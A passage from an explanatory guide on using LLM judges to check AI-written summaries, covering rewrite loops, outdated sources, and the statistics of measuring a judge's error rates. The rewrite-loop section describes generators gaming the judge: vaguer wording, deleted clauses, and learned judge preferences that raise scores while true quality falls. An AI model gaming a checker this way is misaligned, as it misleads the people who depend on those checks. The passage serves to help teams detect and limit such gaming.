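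Simple rules can catch some errors without a noticeable delay. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an answer's numbers, identifiers and quotations appear in its source material. On small invented cases, this took about 2.5 millionths of a second. Gupta built it to test software before release, but the same rules could run before a judge does.

Number checks can't replace the judge, since neither the contractor nor the refund clause contains a number. Depending on their rules, they can also miss wrong numbers. Gupta's program ignores single digits and treats a comma as a break, so if a summary gave the number of double charges as 3,200, the program would look only for "200", find it inside "4,200" and miss the error.

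A system also needs a rule for when the judge times out or returns something unreadable. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to reference scores. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge then returned text without scores, and the software filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was near the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program kept the broken prompt. In a groundedness check with a pass mark of 3, the same default would pass every summary that the judge failed to score.

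### Rewriting until the judge passes the summary

In a rewrite loop, the judge reports what is wrong, the generator writes a new draft and the judge checks that one. This would work well if the new drafts were independent of the first. In the first example, the fault rate among accepted summaries would still be 0.65%, but nearly every reader would get a summary. But a generator that has misread a passage may well misread it again, and then each new draft gives the judge another chance to miss the fault. If a fault survives every rewrite and the judge catches it 80% of the time, independently on each draft, then with two retries it gets through 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single check.

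The generator can also use the judge's feedback to pass the check without correcting the summary. If the judge flags "refunds have been issued", the generator might write "the company is handling refunds", which is vague enough to pass a groundedness check but gives the support desk less information. Deleting the clause would also pass, so the system should check completeness again after each rewrite.

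The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments in which a generator repeatedly revised its work for a judge, and the judge's scores could keep rising while the true quality fell. Wahi saw a similar pattern in loops that rewrote prompts, and concludes that the judge's errors don't average out, because a search for higher scores tends to find the cases where the judge is too generous. One cause Wahi identifies is keeping the generator in the same conversation, where it accumulates the judge's objections and can learn what scores well with that judge.

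Using a different model for the final check only partly helps. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cites an earlier finding that scores are inflated when the same model writes and judges. In the paper's own experiments, however, judges from other model families also missed the errors.

The effect can outlast a single summary if the team uses the verdicts to train the generator. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model trained this way inherits its judge's blind spots and can turn a slight tendency in the judge into a fixed rule, and a panel of judges doesn't fully prevent this. If the judge accepts any statement about refunds when the source mentions refunds, the training doesn't reward the generator for mentioning the 300 exceptions.

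Rewriting works better when the check is reliable and identifies the exact error. In DTScribe's second loop, a rule-based program checks a formal model of the system and reports the faulty lines. With up to four retries, the share of valid formal models from gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized generator, rose by an average of 40 percentage points. The smallest generator gained only 4 points, so a weak generator may not be able to use even precise feedback. Most claims in a summary have no such rule-based test, but a judge can at least quote the faulty clause and the source sentence that contradicts it.

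One or two retries are probably enough. If the last draft still fails, it should go to a person or be replaced by the source. Generating each new draft from the source and the specific correction, without the full history of objections, gives the generator less information about the judge.

### When the source itself is wrong

The judge reads the same source as the generator, so it can miss an error that the generator copies from that source. Suppose the remaining 300 customers got their refunds on 10 March, and a support agent reads the outage summary on 20 March. Even a corrected summary saying that 300 are still waiting would be out of date. The judge would rightly find it grounded and complete, but the agent would give customers the wrong answer. A larger judge or a panel wouldn't help, because neither would have the newer information. The same happens if a search program retrieves the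 original report but not a later update.

Automatic correction can make this worse. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the generator answers 5%. The source gives the rate as 4.5% "as of July 2024", so the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." This drops the date, and if the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. When Microsoft launched the feature, it said that correction improves consistency with the sources but doesn't guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *microsoft unveils ai hallucination correction tool*. In its documentation, Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

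Some of that work can be automatic. Before the generator starts, the system can check the document's date and whether a newer version exists, and refuse to summarise a withdrawn document. It can also print the source's date above every summary. "As of 5 March, 300 customers are still waiting" remains true after the refunds arrive, and the date prompts the agent to look for something newer. Text inside a source can also mislead the judge, so a team should be careful about whose documents it lets into the system.

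## Measuring the judge's error rates on one's own summaries

Every calculation about thresholds and reviewing hours starts from the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. A team can't copy these from a published test, because they depend on the judge, the generator, the sources, the prompt and the people who supplied the labels. The team has to label some of its own summaries, and may need thousands of labels when faults are rare.

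### Why published figures don't carry over

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark two models' answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives each judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

| Judge and subject | Gemma 3 12B's answers | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
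|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Gemma 4 was a decent judge of mathematics but nearly useless on Gemma 3's biology answers. When Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on one model's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, one biology comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The test used exam answers, but nothing suggests that sharing error rates between models is safer for summaries.

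A judge's errors can also vary within a single test. In Kochelka and colleagues' study of generated texts, Kimi K3 scored texts based on true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, and texts based on false facts 0.16 points higher. Earlier sections described similar shifts with longer sources and small changes to the prompt.

The choice of labellers matters at least as much. SummEval's 1,600 news summaries have ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they evidently valued something different from the experts rather than answering at random. A published agreement figure is therefore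 relevant only if its labellers valued the same things in a summary as the team's readers do.

### Labelling a sample

The team starts with a written rubric, which the labellers and the judge should share. It has to settle difficult cases in advance, such as whether true background knowledge counts as unsupported and whether "refunds have been issued" is a fault when 300 customers are still waiting.

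Some summaries will remain ambiguous, and forcing labellers to pick one answer can distort the results. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the judges that look best under forced choice can be among the worst when more than one reasonable answer is allowed, because people and judges resolve ambiguity differently. Giving labellers a third option, "could go either way", avoids this and lets the team calculate the judge's error rates with and without the ambiguous cases.

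At least two people should label the summaries independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Kochelka and colleagues hid both the judge's initial scores and the names of the generators. Labelling every summary twice doubles the work, so some teams have two people label only part of the sample. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators labelled the same 49 claims, agreed on 87.8%, and then each labelled different claims. Such a percentage means little when faults are rare. If two people each mark 3% of summaries as faulty but never mark the same one, they still agree on 94%. The team should look at how often both people mark the same summary as faulty.

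The team then splits the labelled summaries into two piles, one for improving the judge's prompt and one for measuring the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that the piles must share no items and that the team must draw the measuring pile at random. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, DeepSeek's poor performance on new texts showed up only in the measuring pile. If the team tries several prompts on the measuring pile and keeps the best, that prompt's score will be too high.

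The team has to repeat the measurement when the judge, the generator or the sources change. If only the judge changes, the old labels are still valid, so the team only has to run the new judge on the same summaries. This takes minutes and would have alerted MagicSchool to the vendor upgrade that disrupted one of its judges. A new generator or a new kind of source produces different summaries, which need new labels.

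### How many summaries to label

The number of faulty summaries needed to estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

If the judge's sensitivity is near 80%, estimating it to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires about 62 faulty summaries (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). If 3% of summaries are faulty, the team has to label about 2,070 drawn at random to find 62. At ten minutes each, this takes one person 345 hours. A margin of 5 points would require four times as many summaries.

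A sample of 100 summaries would contain three faulty ones on average, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none. The rarer the fault, the more likely a sample is to miss it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, ran a pilot on 102 items before its main labelling round. One label later turned out to apply to 0.7% of items, so the pilot had a 49% chance of containing no example of it.

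About 2,008 of the same 2,070 labelled summaries are sound, which is enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point. Random labelling therefore gives a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate but a poor estimate of the miss rate.

### Labelling more of the flagged summaries

Finding faulty summaries takes less work if more of the labelled summaries are ones the judge flagged, since a third of those are faulty in the previous section's example of 10,000 summaries. This works well for measuring the precision of flags, which takes about 85 labelled flags for a margin of 10 points. Measuring sensitivity also requires labelling summaries that the judge passed, because they contain all the faults it missed.

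Suppose the team labels 200 of the 725 flagged summaries and 1,700 of the 9,275 that passed:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 725 | 9,275 |
| Labelled | 200 | 1,700 |
| Faulty among those labelled | 66 | 11 |
| Summaries that each labelled one represents | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Estimated faulty summaries | 239 | 60 |

The labelled sample contains a larger share of flagged summaries than the full set, so the team multiplies each count by the number of summaries that each labelled one represents. This gives a sensitivity of 239 / (239 + 60), or 80%, and a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. Unweighted counts would overstate both, giving a sensitivity of 66/77, or 86%, and a false-alarm rate of 7.4%.

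This sample is close to the best possible split, but it only reduces the number of labels needed from 2,070 to about 1,900. More extreme splits do worse. If the team labelled 200 of each kind, each labelled pass would represent 46 summaries. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if those 200 passes contained no fault, 84% if they contained one and 72% if they contained two.

To save much labelling, the team needs a way to find the passes most likely to contain a fault, such as the judge's own score or the verdict of a stricter judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends a design of this kind, in which the judge rates everything and people spend more time on the kinds of item where its ratings predict human ratings poorly. If a stricter judge could flag 1,500 doubtful passes that included three-quarters of the missed faults, about 1,270 labels would be enough.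 The team would still have to label some of the remaining passes, because two judges often miss the same faults.

### Planted errors

A much faster way to get 62 faulty summaries is to make them, by changing a date in a sound summary or deleting an exception. Labeling them then takes almost no work. But the measured sensitivity applies only to the kinds of error someone planted. An invented contractor is easy to plant, but a clause that is literally true but misleading takes more thought, and a generator's real mistakes may be subtler than either.

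If the judge catches 95% of planted errors but only 80% of real ones, a team relying on the planted-error rate would expect 15 of 300 faulty summaries to reach readers, when 60 would. Planted errors are better suited to checking that a new prompt or model still catches what the old one caught. They can also reveal an unusable judge, since one that misses obvious planted errors is unlikely to catch real ones.

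### Correcting an estimated fault rate

Once a team knows its judge's error rates, it can estimate how many summaries are faulty without labelling each new batch. The judge flags some faulty summaries and some sound ones, so

flagged share = fault rate × sensitivity + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

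In the example of 10,000 summaries, the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it flagged 7.25% of the summaries. The formula gives (7.25 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 3%, which is the true rate. If the flagged share rose to 11% the next month, the estimate would be 8%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

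The correction applies only to the total. The team learns that about 300 of its 10,000 summaries are faulty, but not which ones, and each of the judge's verdicts is as likely to be wrong as before.

When faults are rare, the estimate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the team had measured a rate of 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give an estimate of 4.3%, and with 6% it would give 1.7%. Small samples can't measure the rate that precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that classified 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. That is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Whenever the judge called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar,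 the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, and writing f for the fault rate, s for sensitivity, a for the false-alarm rate and p for the flagged share, the variance of the estimate is

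[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + f² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − a)²

where n is the number of summaries that the judge checked, m₀ the number of labelled sound summaries and m₁ the number of labelled faulty ones. With 100 labels of each kind, the example's estimate is 3% plus or minus 5.6 points, which is no use to anyone. With 2,000 sound and 100 faulty, the margin is 1.4 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the sound summaries in a random sample aren't wasted.

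But if people have just labelled 2,070 random summaries, the team can count the faulty ones directly. This gives a fault rate of 3% plus or minus 0.7 points, about half the margin of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction beats a direct count only when the judge is accurate and the fault rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chat responses, met this condition, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on an easier benchmark.

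The correction is more useful in later months, when there are no new labels. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays valid when the fault rate changes, provided that the judge still flags faulty and sound summaries at the same rates as before. Planted errors can violate this condition from the start, and Fiedler's biology results show that a change of generator can violate it severely. A few hundred fresh labels each quarter would be enough to detect a large change in the false-alarm rate, but they would include too few faults to estimate sensitivity well.

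### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of verdicts. The team counts the faults that people found in a random sample, then adjusts the count if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusual:

fault rate = people's rate in the sample + w × (judge's flagged share elsewhere − judge's flagged share in the sample)

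Suppose people check 1,000 of 10,000 summaries and find faults in 3.4%. The judge flags 7.8% of those 1,000 but only 7.2% of the other 9,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of faulty summaries than the rest. The correction subtracts w times this 0.6-point difference from the human figure. The weight w depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. Here it is about 0.3, so the estimate falls to 3.2%. If the judge is useless, w is zero and the estimate stays at 3.4%.

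Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) derived a limit on how much labelling this can save in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's labels, the judge makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, however many summaries it checks. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random sample. For the example's judge, ρ² is 0.24, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most about 1,320 human labels alone.

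Their main result is that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the generator's output, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit can apply to any good summariser, not just to the newest models. In the example, the judge assesses 94.6% of summaries correctly, while the generator gets 97% of them right. If 30% of the summaries were faulty, the same judge would make each human label worth up to 2.4 labels used without a judge.

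A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 3% of summaries had faults, a program that flagged 3% at random would agree with the labels 94% of the time and report the right fault rate, but its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the faults. In experiments on exam questions and chat responses, Dorner and colleagues found that judges reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Their limit applies to estimating a rate, so it doesn't rule out using a judge to find individual faults.

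### Whether a judge can replace a labeller

A team may also want to know whether the judge could replace one of its labellers. Raw agreement can't settle this, because people disagree with one another too. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a statistical procedure in which at least three people label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each agree with the others. When the labels are scores on a scale, the judge has the advantage on an item if its score is closer than the left-out person's to the average of the remaining people's scores, as *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) explains. The judge passes if it does well enough against more than half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once.

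The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs of texts each, which was too few per person for the test's main result to be informative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement and needs only three or more labels per item, from any people. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three labels each, replaces one label with the judge's and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if disagreement grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, it has to stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

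As the number of items grows, this version accepts an unsuitable judge at most 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues ran it on 18 models and 20 datasets, 11 of which the older tests couldn't handle. Replacing a person with the judge was justified in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95, still less than half, when each judge used its best prompt.

They found that about 100 items are often enough. But if 3% of a team's summaries are faulty, 100 random items would contain only about three faulty ones, so a judge could pass without showing that it can find any. The standard also depends on how accurate the labellers are. Airbnb's ordinary annotators caught 46% of the untruthful notes, so a judge that did no better could pass as a replacement for one of them while missing more than half of the faults.
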